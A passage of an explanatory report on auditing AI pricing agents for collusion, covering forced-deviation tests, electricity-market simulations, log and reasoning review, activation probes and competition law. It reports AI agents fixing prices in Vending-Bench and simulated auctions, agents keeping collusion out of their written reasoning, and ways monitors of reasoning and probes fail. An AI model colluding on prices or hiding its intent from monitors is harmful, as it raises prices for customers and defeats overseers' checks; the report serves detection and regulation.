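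A forced price cut of 10 per cent revealed a difference between the agents. Those that had trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so the undercutter gained 39 per cent of one round's competitive profit. They had learned not to undercut, but they had not learned to punish undercutting. The agent that had trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full and kept its price low for several rounds, so the undercutter lost 18 per cent of one round's competitive profit.

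This deterrence was weak. The agent's copies held a high price and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival. When Tran and Yu varied the size of the cut, cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, but cuts of 20 per cent were not. Among the language models they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

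If high prices come from the shared learning bias that Dou and colleagues described, the agents may not punish a deviation. Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders had this bias and went 86 per cent of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet a forced deviation drew no reaction and was profitable. A negative result from this test therefore does not settle whether customers are paying too much.

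The test can also miss agents that do punish. Tran and Yu tried it on language-model traders they instructed to retaliate. It detected them when each trader could see the other's orders. But when the traders saw only the total flow of orders, as on an anonymous exchange, random trades set off the retaliation so often that a forced deviation made no measurable difference.

### Four generators on a seven-node grid

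Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied forced deviations to a simulated power market in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026). They adapted a seven-node benchmark grid that other researchers had designed to make strong collusion possible. Four generators with capacities of 35 to 42 MW, 157 MW in total, supply a fixed demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Any three of the generators could meet demand if the lines had no limits.

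The study's 18 market environments combine those three levels of demand with three sets of running costs, each with and without limits on the lines. In the most equal set, every generator costs €20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, while in the least equal, two cost €20, one €40 and one €1.

Each agent chooses one number, β, which sets how steeply its offers rise above its true cost:

offer = true cost + β × (output so far / capacity)

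The simulation turns this line into 12 equal blocks. With a cost of €20 and a β of 60, the first block costs €22.50 per MWh and the last €77.50. After each auction, an agent sees its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' bids.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the agents for 100,000 auctions in each environment and measured their behaviour in the last 10,000. In a market with an auction every five minutes, this training would take 347 days. The agents bid at random in the first 4,000 auctions, and their random exploration gradually faded out during training.

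To choose cases for closer testing, the researchers calculated the markup, the variation in prices, and how closely the agents' bids moved together. They also calculated what they call the *best response deviation gain*:

(profit from the best alternative bid − profit from the learned bid) / profit from the learned bid

with the rivals' learned bids held fixed. This is the agent's regret as a share of its profit. For the gas plant at $140, it is (4,450 − 2,250) / 2,250, or 0.98, so undercutting would nearly double its profit for one round. The measure breaks down for an agent that earns nothing, such as firm C in the earlier example, because the formula then divides by zero.

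Markups were modest in the environments without line limits and substantially higher in those with limits, particularly when demand was high and the generators' costs were similar. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou looked for environments where prices were stable enough to disturb, the agents were not all bidding at the maximum, and at least one agent could gain by deviating. They selected three, all with line limits. They give no numerical thresholds for this choice and did not run the behavioural tests on the other 15, so the results cannot show how often collusion arises.

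They then applied three criteria:

- **Punishment.** For a number of rounds, one agent has to submit whatever bid would earn it the most if its rivals repeated their latest bids. The case passes if the rivals temporarily bid lower, reduce the deviator's profit, and then return to their old bids.
- **Dependence on memory and foresight.** The researchers retrain the agents with a very low discount factor and very little memory. If the high prices depended on a threat of punishment, they should fall.
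- **Deviations that pay only briefly.** Starting from the learned bids, the agents take turns switching to their best response, over and over. The case passes if the first agents to switch earn more at first but eventually earn less than they did before.

| | Low demand, large cost differences | Low demand, medium cost differences | Medium demand, large cost differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deviation | Rivals bid lower, then returned | Two of three rivals did so | No clear response |
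| Little memory or foresight | Punishment disappeared | Punishment disappeared | No punishment before or after |
| Repeated best responses | Early gains, then mostly lower profits | Early gains, then lower profits for all | No such pattern |
| The study's conclusion | Consistent with collusion | Consistent with collusion | Structural market power |

In the second case, one generator barely reacted to the deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that its two rivals could punish the deviator without its help, so it had no reason to share the cost. This is plausible, but they did not test it. In the third case, the agents also kept prices above the competitive level. They seem to have managed this because full transmission lines made their plants hard to replace.

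### Weaknesses of the electricity study

The second criterion did not work as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected. Retraining the agents with little memory or foresight did not consistently lower their bids. Some bids rose and others fell, and in the third case they hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the forced deviation with the retrained agents, the punishment had disappeared in the two low-demand cases, and they counted this as evidence of collusion.

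That support is weak because an agent with almost no memory cannot react to a past deviation for any reason, including ordinary competition. The response was therefore very likely to disappear whether or not it had been a punishment. Lowering the discount factor and leaving the memory alone would have been more informative, because the agents could still have noticed the deviation but would have had little reason to give up profit to punish it. The high bids that remained after retraining suggest that much of the markup came from the grid and needed no coordination.

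The first criterion has no baseline for ordinary competition. When one generator starts bidding aggressively, a rival that cares only about the current round may also bid lower to keep its sales, then raise its bids when the aggressive bidding ends. The study's graphs would show a fall and a recovery whether or not the agents were coordinating. Comparing each rival's bids with its best response in that round would have helped to distinguish coordination from ordinary competition.

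A shared learning mistake could satisfy the third criterion. In the earlier example, where two battery owners hold back, one could raise its profit from $2,250 to about $2,530 by switching to its best response of 112.5 MWh. If both then keep switching to their best responses, they end up with $2,000 each. The first owner's profit rises and then falls below its starting level whether the owners were holding back because of a threat or because their agents had explored poorly.

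The agents also did not train independently. In the study, one neural network, the actor, chose an agent's bids, and another, the critic, estimated how profitable those bids would be. The actors used only their own history when bidding, and the agents did not exchange messages. But during training, the critics could use joint market information, which real competitors would not normally have about each other. The set-up is closer to a software supplier training several clients' agents together than to rival firms building their own.

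Costs and demand never changed within an environment, so once exploration had ended, only another generator's bid could cause an unexpected fall in price. The agents therefore faced none of the noise that hides undercutting in a real market.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou do not mention repeating any training run with a different random seed, although chance can decide whether an agent learns to punish. In Tran and Yu's experiment, five of the nine runs against the undercutting rival did not produce a pair that enforced high prices, so a researcher who did only one run would more likely than not have missed the effect. The electricity study therefore shows that punishment can emerge on this grid, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

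The researchers argue that limiting each agent to a single number made collusion harder to learn, which makes their finding more convincing. That is not certain, because restricting agents' strategies made collusion more durable in Eschenbaum and colleagues' tests.

### Retaliation after any disturbance

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether a rival's response to a forced price cut is a punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market and got the familiar result: after a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices later returned to their old pattern.

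The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as if the agent had undercut it. It would be odd for a cartel to punish a member for raising its price, although a punishment rule could in theory respond to any departure from the usual price.

The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. A pair of these agents can be in only 225 situations. Once learning is off, each situation always leads to the same next one, so the pair must eventually settle at fixed prices or repeat a cycle. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same final prices or cycle, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs.

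The profit from undercutting is a better guide to deterrence than the shape of the rival's response. A one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of the trained pairs. Because the rival's table was fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could also calculate the most profitable plan against it, including undercuts that lasted many rounds. That plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, so the rivals' responses did not deter well-planned undercutting.

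This seriously weakens the standard test as proof of a stable cartel. It matters less for detection, because a firm may never discover the better plan, and customers pay the high price in the meantime. The plan might also stop working against a rival that was still learning. An auditor can account for both findings by forcing price increases as well as cuts, and by trying longer deviations. If the agents are too complex for an exact calculation, the auditor could train another program to earn as much as possible against them, though failing to find a profitable plan this way would not prove that none exists.

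Another approach is to map an agent's responses in every situation it can face. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) draws each situation as a point, with an arrow to the one that follows. Across three ways of training agents, high prices were consistently signalled by the number of arrows leading directly into the situation where the agents settled, and by the extent to which routes between situations passed through a single point. The method needs no cost data, demand data or source code, but it detects only collusion that resumes after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results also suggest caution, because a graph in which every situation leads back to high prices may not contain a threat of punishment.

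### Getting the agents and rebuilding the market

Testing one firm's agent against a standard opponent can miss collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from separate training runs, the index of collusion fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The auditor therefore needs copies of the agents that faced each other in the market, ideally from the same date.

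No single firm can arrange this test, and rivals that shared their bidding software with each other would create a new competition problem. A regulator could collect the agents instead, if the law allowed it. *Algorithmic Collusion and Scrutiny* (2020) proposes giving Australia's competition regulator the power to test firms' algorithms for anti-competitive effects and to request data before it has found a breach. Language-model agents are harder to test, because the firm may rent the model from a developer that has since changed or withdrawn it.

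The simulator has to reproduce the timing of the real market. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found that the results of such experiments depend on whether agents change their prices at the same time. When agents updated at different times and saw only the rival's average price since their own last change, collusion was fragile. It was much more robust when they could see the rival's current price. A simulator that makes all agents act at the same time may suit a sealed electricity auction but give misleading results for an order book.

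The auditor can check the simulator by replaying a past week with the forecasts, outages and prices that the agents received at the time. If the copies do not produce roughly the bids that the firms submitted, the simulator is missing something, and the auditor should fix it before forcing any deviations.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how a language model behaves. Tran and Yu added one line to their agents' prompts, giving a "reference price" of 1.34. Of 19 trained agents, 16 opened at exactly that price in at least 97 per cent of sessions, and 12 charged it in at least 90 per cent of all rounds. Without the line, most of the 19 had charged about 2.00. A sandbox that left out a price forecast, or added a number missing from the live prompt, could change an agent's behaviour in the same way.

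This is sensitivity to wording and does not show that the agents recognised a test. But a capable model might bid more competitively if it noticed that the date was wrong, that the news had stopped or that a rival had made an implausible offer. The replay check would reveal this change if it affected the agent's ordinary bids, but not if it occurred only after the forced undercut.

### Harrington's proposal to ban some algorithms

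In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), the economist Joseph Harrington proposes building competition law around tests of this kind. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. American courts look for communication between firms partly because they cannot see a manager's strategy. A program's strategy can in principle be observed, so Harrington would prohibit pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not anyone made an agreement.

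In his simplest example, two firms choose between a high and a low price, and the law bans any algorithm whose price depends on the rival's past prices. He stresses that this rule would be too crude for a real market. Investigators could look for a prohibited property in two ways. *Static testing* means reading the program without running it, which can work for a Q-learner's table but probably not for a neural network. *Dynamic testing* means feeding the program different prices, costs and market conditions and recording how it responds. A forced deviation is a dynamic test in which the rivals' agents are also running.

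Harrington suggests judging a proposed ban by its *likelihood ratio*:

probability that the ban covers a colluding algorithm / probability that it covers a competing one

If a ban covered 80 per cent of colluding algorithms and 5 per cent of competing ones, the ratio of the two shares would be 16. If it covered every colluding algorithm but also 80 per cent of competing ones, the ratio would be only 1.25, and the ban would mostly punish ordinary business. The ratio should be reasonably high, but Harrington does not recommend maximising it, because the narrowest ban might permit most collusion.

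He sets out three steps for finding suitable properties. Researchers would first simulate markets in which learning algorithms sometimes compete and sometimes collude. They would then look for properties that the algorithms have when prices are high and lack when prices are competitive. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden, to see whether the ban made high prices rarer without distorting competitive prices. The recent studies of forced deviations and strategy graphs mostly contribute to the first two steps.

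Harrington thinks useful properties, such as estimating demand and adjusting quickly to market conditions, are probably distinct from those that support collusion. This seems too optimistic for electricity. A battery's agent has to forecast the evening price, and an obvious input is recent prices, which depend partly on rivals' bids. A workable ban would have to target something narrower, such as a response to undercutting that costs the agent profit now and makes the undercut unprofitable. That ban would still miss agents that share a learning bias and the seller in the previous section that raised prices by choosing them at random and never reacting to anyone.

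He also argues that a well-defined test would help firms obey the law, because they could program an agent to check itself regularly. In the United States, he would base the ban on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition, because he does not think independently chosen learning algorithms violate the Sherman Act's ban on agreements in restraint of trade.

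Harrington acknowledges that an agent that keeps learning may have changed since it set the suspicious prices. Firms would have to keep dated copies of their agents for a test to be reliable. He also accepts that nobody can test every possible input, but suggests it may be enough to vary the rivals' prices under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions. Hartline and colleagues are more doubtful, because a test can show very little about how an agent responds to inputs that did not come up in the simulation but later appear in the market.

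That concern applies to some of Tran and Yu's agents. The researchers inserted price wars into the training of four agents, and all four learned to start one when a rival undercut them. When tested against copies of themselves, three of the four started price wars only in situations like those in which they had learned to, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At the price where they normally settled, they matched a 10 per cent cut once and the undercutter gained, so an auditor who tested them only at that price would have found no effective punishment.

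## Reading the agents' messages, reasoning and internal states

A forced deviation shows how an agent reacts, but not why. If the agent runs on a language model, part of the reason may be in its prompt, messages, notes or written reasoning. An investigator with access to the model itself can also examine its internal calculations. These records can help distinguish coordination from market power or herding, but only if the text was related to the bid.

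### What to log

For every bid, a firm should keep what the model received and what it produced:

- the full prompt, including any prices, forecasts and news that the firm's program inserted
- every message to or from another agent, with the time and the recipients
- the agent's memory notes as they stood when it made the bid
- each call to an outside tool, such as a price forecaster, and the result
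- the model's written reasoning, and whether this is the full text or a summary
- the bid, the exact model version and the settings that control randomness in its output

Old versions of an agent's notes matter because agents overwrite them. In the auctions simulated by Agrawal and colleagues, each agent could revise a strategy scratchpad as it traded, so the final version would not show what a seller was planning when it set an earlier price. Since the EU's record-keeping rules don't mention prompts, a firm may have kept its orders but not the text that led to them.

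### Searching the text

Competing bidders also think about their rivals, so a mention of a rival proves little. The investigator should look for what the agent expects rivals to do in response to its own bid. Take the gas and oil plants from the earlier example, with running costs of $50 and $80. The gas plant's agent might write any of these invented notes:

| Note | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| "Oil can't go below $80, so $79 still sells everything." | Unilateral market power |
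| "If I offer $139, oil will drop to $80 for days. Stay at $140." | Fear of punishment, and possibly tacit coordination |
| "Oil and I agreed on $140." | Explicit agreement |
| "The forecast says $140, so offer $140." | Herding, if the oil plant's agent uses the same forecast |

An agent in a five-minute market makes 288 bids a day, too many for people to read, so a second language model can screen them first. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score each seller's reasoning in every round from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). They left out the sellers' messages to see how much the reasoning alone revealed. A reviewer that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of honest bids would raise about three false alarms per agent per day.

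People should check a sample of the reviewer's work. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of language-model agents that talked for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. In some committees, certain agents had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. A separate model labelled which option each message argued for. Three people independently labelled 60 of the messages, and their majority label matched the model's 97 per cent of the time.

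The reviewer should also work without seeing the outcome. Mohsin and Rahman asked two language models to pick out the secret colluders and measured their accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both models scored 0.97 with the vote visible and 0.67 without it. In a market, a reviewer that sees the prices may do little more than flag high ones, which a price screen can do with less computation.

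### Checking whether the text drove the bid

An agent may write about retaliation and then choose its bid for some other reason. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, propose a definition of collusion with a causal condition: without the communication, the agent would not have taken the harmful action. They use a weaker definition in their own experiments because investigators can't always rerun the agents. An auditor with a working copy of the gas plant's agent could test the condition as follows:

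1. Restore the agent to the moment before a suspicious $140 offer, with all of its inputs.
2. Rerun the offer 200 times without changes, because the model's output is partly random.
3. Delete the note about the oil plant's retaliation and run another 200 times.
4. As a control, put that note back, delete an unrelated one of similar length, and run 200 more.

Suppose the agent offers $140 in 180 of the unchanged runs, 60 of the runs without the warning and 176 of the control runs. The warning then caused most of the $140 offers in the unchanged runs. If the agent had still offered $140 about 180 times without the warning, the note might have been an afterthought, or the agent might have had the same information from another source, such as a price history in its prompt that showed the oil plant's earlier retaliation. The auditor should therefore edit the notes, messages and price history separately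 and then together.

Investigators can also delete parts of the firm's instructions and check whether the bid changes. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents charged less when the prompt mentioned that undercutting brings more sales. But a change in the bid doesn't prove coordination, since deleting the plant's running cost would change the bid too. The change is evidence of coordination only if the deleted text concerns a rival's response or an understanding with a rival.

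An auditor can also edit the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still offers $140 after the auditor replaces the passage about retaliation with an argument for undercutting, the written reasoning probably did not determine the offer. A firm that rents its model may be unable to run this version of the test, because the developer may not let customers supply edited reasoning.

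### Price fixing in simulated auctions

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round. A lot was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, and the researchers treated the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. They instructed each agent to earn as much as possible for its company. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The researchers did not suggest in the prompt that sellers use these messages to fix prices, but they expected capable models to take the channel as a hint.

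The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1. The sellers who could talk got higher coordination scores and asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. In further sessions, the researchers either told the sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages or added a demand from the chief executive for higher margins.

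| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

The sellers who talked did not earn more than the silent ones, apparently because their high prices lost them many trades. The averages imply that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 80 for the silent sellers. The margins of error for the two profit figures overlap, but there is no sign that talking raised profits over the full session. The attempt to coordinate would not have been visible from the profits alone, and the messages alone would have made it look like a successful cartel.

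The rise to $96 is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. The chief executive wrote in a message that management scored sellers on the average price of their trades and would decommission those without healthy margins. Each seller therefore had a reason to ask for a higher price whatever the others did. Monitoring also made almost no difference to the price once the sellers were under this pressure.

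A post on the forum LessWrong, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a similar experiment with thirteen models, most of them from 2025. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its cumulative profit and described the agent as solely an execution algorithm, with others responsible for wider strategy and risk. The agents could use a chat channel or stay silent, and the prompt did not hint at coordination. With every model tested, the sellers proposed common minimum prices, took turns at the best trades, or both.

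OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each agent's conduct out of ten for illegality. Grok 4 received at least seven in 75 per cent of its games, o3 itself in 51 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and Grok 3 Beta in 19 per cent. These rates are hard to rely on because the post does not give the number of games or compare o3's scores with human judgement.

The scores also mix different kinds of conduct. In games where sellers could not message one another, o3 gave a score of nine out of ten to a seller that repeatedly arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. This probably helped the pair trade ahead of their rivals and might break an exchange's rules, but it did not involve sellers coordinating to keep the price high.

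### Claude's vending-machine cartel

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. The model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as it can in a simulated year. According to Inc., it can set prices, choose its stock and negotiate with suppliers. In Arena mode, the competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location.

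Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in Arena mode, that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" Accounts differ on who joined. The fan site Claude World says all three competitors (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) accepted $3 for water and $2.50 for standard items. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival. A cartel of two would still have faced competition from the other machines, but if all four took part, customers had no cheaper machine at that location.

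In its note, the model linked its proposal to the later prices, a link that price data could not show. But it wrote the note afterwards and may have been wrong about the cause. Rerunning the simulation without the proposal would show whether the rivals would have charged $3 anyway. The $8,017 average balance cited in many reports doesn't measure the cartel's profits, because it comes from five runs in which Opus 4.6 had no competitors.

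Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

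Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so a raw count of suspicious messages would exaggerate the difference between the two models. The share of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5.

Agents may also break an agreement recorded in their logs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

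### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. For each agent it calculates

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

where each z is an activation and each w is a weight that the probe learned from labelled examples. A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like those of known colluders.

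Rose and colleagues tested probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to collude. They combined the agents' scores in several ways, such as taking the highest score or subtracting the average of the lowest two from the average of the highest two. If the four scores were 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the first method would give 2.1 and the second 1.9. A committee counts as suspicious if the combined score exceeds a set threshold.

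Probes for all four language models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on committees discussing subjects absent from the training data. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on a card game unlike the committees. The probes did worse on six other unfamiliar kinds of task, including stock manipulation and sabotage of computer code. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent, the best method for one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, caught only 38 per cent of collusive runs. That figure is uncertain because the test had at most 36 honest runs, and one false alarm in 36 is almost 3 per cent.

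The probes were weakest when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one test, pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The researchers are not sure whether this was collusion or poor judgement. Three of Rose and colleagues' five methods did no better than chance in this test, and the best scored 0.73.

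Mohsin and Rahman argue that probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. Earlier tests compared agents that had received this instruction with agents that had not, so a probe could succeed without detecting a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text the model processed.

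The researchers also gave agents identical instructions and let each one decide whether to collude; 1,802 did and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices could still separate colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction, so activations contain some information about the decision. When used as a monitor, however, the best version caught only 45 per cent of attempts with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

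A firm might also train an agent so that it colludes without any instruction in the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman simulated this by training some agents on the replies of earlier colluders. Their better probe nearly always scored these agents higher than honest ones. But at the threshold they had set on the original committees, it also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of honest runs. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of the collusive runs. An auditor would have to reset the threshold using honest sessions from the market being audited.

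None of these tests involved agents bidding against one another in repeated auctions. To build a probe for that setting, researchers could give many agents the same prompt, then compare those that undercut a rival when it is profitable with those that don't. The auditor would need access to every agent's activations. Firms that rent a model over the internet usually lack this access, so the model's developer would have to cooperate.

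### When the records contain little or nothing

A reinforcement-learning bidder produces no written reasoning, so the investigator has to rely on the earlier tests. Language-model agents can also coordinate without sending messages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that sellers with no explicit channel for coordination could end up keeping prices high, and that warnings against collusion often failed to stop this.

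Even agents that write a great deal may not reveal their collusion, and in two experiments a clean transcript was poor evidence of honest behaviour. In 57 per cent of the attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the 229 collusive rounds in Rose and colleagues' checking task and found only two in which an agent's written explanation or later reflections revealed any collusion.

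A model could also copy a pattern in past prices and then give a sensible business reason for the result. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. Rose and colleagues also cite research showing that monitoring written reasoning becomes unreliable under training pressure. If a firm penalised its agent for writing about price wars, the agent might therefore stop mentioning them but still submit the same bids.

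Agents could in theory hide signals in ordinary-looking text, but in one 2026 experiment, agents with no prearranged code did not do so in any of ten runs.

Idowu and colleagues argue that it is nearly impossible to prove whether a language model intended to coordinate or reached a profitable arrangement by accident. Complete logs can still show which agent first proposed a price, which agents accepted it and what each then charged.

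## Deciding what a flag shows and what to do about it

If coordination is rare, most flags will be wrong even when the test is accurate. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 *market-months*, each covering one market for one month, and agents coordinate in 20 of them. The screen catches 80 per cent of the coordinated months and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. That makes 16 correct flags and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the flags are correct.

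### What a second test adds

The effect of further tests is easiest to work out in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag with coordination / chance of a flag without it)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio that Harrington proposed for judging bans on algorithms. Before the screen, the odds of coordination are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The screen's ratio is 80 / 5, or 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 49. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the month, the odds rise to 256 to 49, a probability of about 84 per cent. But the two tests together catch only about 13 of the 20 coordinated months, while the screen alone catches 16.

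The second multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. The errors in a markup and a regret calculation usually aren't, because both rely on the same estimate of running costs. Suppose wrong cost estimates caused 30 of the 49 false flags. The regret calculation would also wrongly flag all 30, plus about one of the other 19. Only 29 per cent of the flags raised by both tests would then be right, barely better than with one test.

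Repeating one test over time has the same problem. If the regulator uses the wrong efficiency for a gas plant, the screen may flag that market every month for a year, and all twelve flags would come from the same error.

A weaker test that relies on different facts can therefore be more useful than a stronger one that shares the screen's benchmark. For example, a test that catches 60 per cent of coordinated months and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest has a ratio of only 6. But if its errors are independent of the screen's, a second flag from this test raises the probability of coordination from 25 to 66 per cent. The timing of agents' reactions to published offers and the text in their logs are good candidates for such a test, since neither depends on an estimate of running costs.

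A clean result on a second test does not rule out coordination. With the original error rates, the probability of coordination after one flag and one clean result is about 6 per cent, still three times the regulator's starting estimate of 2 per cent.

That 2 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody has proved a case of autonomous collusion in a power market. If agents coordinate in only 2 of the 1,000 months, even a month with two independent flags has just a 34 per cent chance of being one of them. If they coordinate in 200, a single flag is right 80 per cent of the time. The error rates are uncertain too, since they mostly come from simulations and human cartels. A regulator can show this uncertainty by publishing the likelihood ratio and the resulting probability at several base rates.

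### An order for the tests

Cheap tests should come first because they reduce the number of expensive ones. Suppose a full investigation of one flagged month takes 30 working days. Investigating all 65 flags would occupy about nine people for a year. If a second, independent screen on data the regulator already holds cuts the list to about 15, two people can do the work. A sensible order is:

1. Check for missing records, and find out who controls each firm's bids.
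2. Screen bids and prices. Outsiders can do some of this, but a market operator or regulator can attach names to the bids.
3. Rerun the auction with estimated costs and calculate each firm's regret.
4. Ask the flagged firms for their actual costs, outage records, contracts and forecasts.
5. Read the agents' prompts, messages and logs, and the contracts with software suppliers.
6. Collect copies of the rival agents and force a deviation.

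As soon as a flag looks serious, the regulator should ask firms to keep dated copies of their agents and the agents' notes as evidence, even if nobody reads them for months.

Each innocent explanation predicts something that the tests can contradict:

| Innocent explanation | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Scarcity | Plants that could have run for less than the price stood idle, after allowing for outages and reserves |
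| A full power line | The idle plants could still have delivered their power when the investigator reruns the auction with the actual line limits |
| Start-up costs or the value of stored energy | The idle plant gave up profit even at the highest plausible cost, judged by the forecast its owner had at the time |
| One firm's market power | The high price lasted only because a rival kept turning down sales that would have been profitable for it |
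| A shared forecast | In a replay with the forecast held fixed, an agent changes its bid when the investigator changes only its rival's past bids |
| An ordinary competitive reaction | After a forced undercut, the rival cuts its price further than its own profit in that round would justify |
| A badly trained agent | The owner could not gain by installing a better agent, because its rivals would retaliate |

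An explanation can also account for only part of a price increase. In the earlier example with firms B and C, B alone could have raised the price from €30 to almost €50. If the price is €70, market power explains about €20 of the €40 increase, and the rest needs another explanation.

### What competition law asks for

Suppose an investigator has ruled out everything in the table, and the agents' bids depend on one another and the firms earn more as a result. This is coordination in the economic sense, but whether it breaks competition law depends mostly on whether the firms reached some kind of understanding.

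EU and UK law prohibit agreements between competitors and also *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but stop short of an agreement. In the 1993 Wood Pulp case, the European Court of Justice held that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. One such explanation would be that two agents learned to punish each other without anyone at either firm knowing. A firm that keeps using its agent after seeing the results of a forced-deviation test could no longer say it didn't know, but it is unclear whether using the agent with that knowledge would amount to a concerted practice.

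The case is easier when firms share an algorithm provider. According to the CMA, firms can break UK law by exchanging information indirectly through such a provider. A firm may be liable if it could reasonably expect a price recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential data, even if nobody told it so. The provider may be liable too. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified as directors or convicted of a crime.

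In the United States, the Sherman Act also requires an agreement, and courts will infer one from circumstantial evidence only if it tends to exclude independent action. Harrington would therefore rely on the Federal Trade Commission Act for agents that learned to collude by themselves.

In Australia, the legal scholar J. Chan argued in 2021 that the Competition and Consumer Act does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the National Electricity Market. Australian Energy Market Commission staff cite this argument and call the legal position unclear, partly because no court has applied the Act to algorithmic pricing. Chan proposed widening the ban on concerted practices so that a regulator could rely on economic analysis after the event and proof that the firm was aware of the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it. The wider ban would cover many autonomous agents, but it leaves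 open what counts as a reasonable step. A firm might satisfy the test by writing "do not collude" in its agent's prompt, even if the instruction had no effect on the agent's bids.

### Rules that need no agreement

Energy regulators have a separate set of rules against manipulation. The EU's REMIT regulation prohibits holding an energy price at an artificial level, whether one firm does it or several together. A firm has a defence if its reasons were legitimate and its orders followed accepted market practice. Britain kept a version of this law, which Ofgem enforces. The equivalent American rule for electricity requires fraud or deception, which would be hard to find in an agent that only keeps its offers high.

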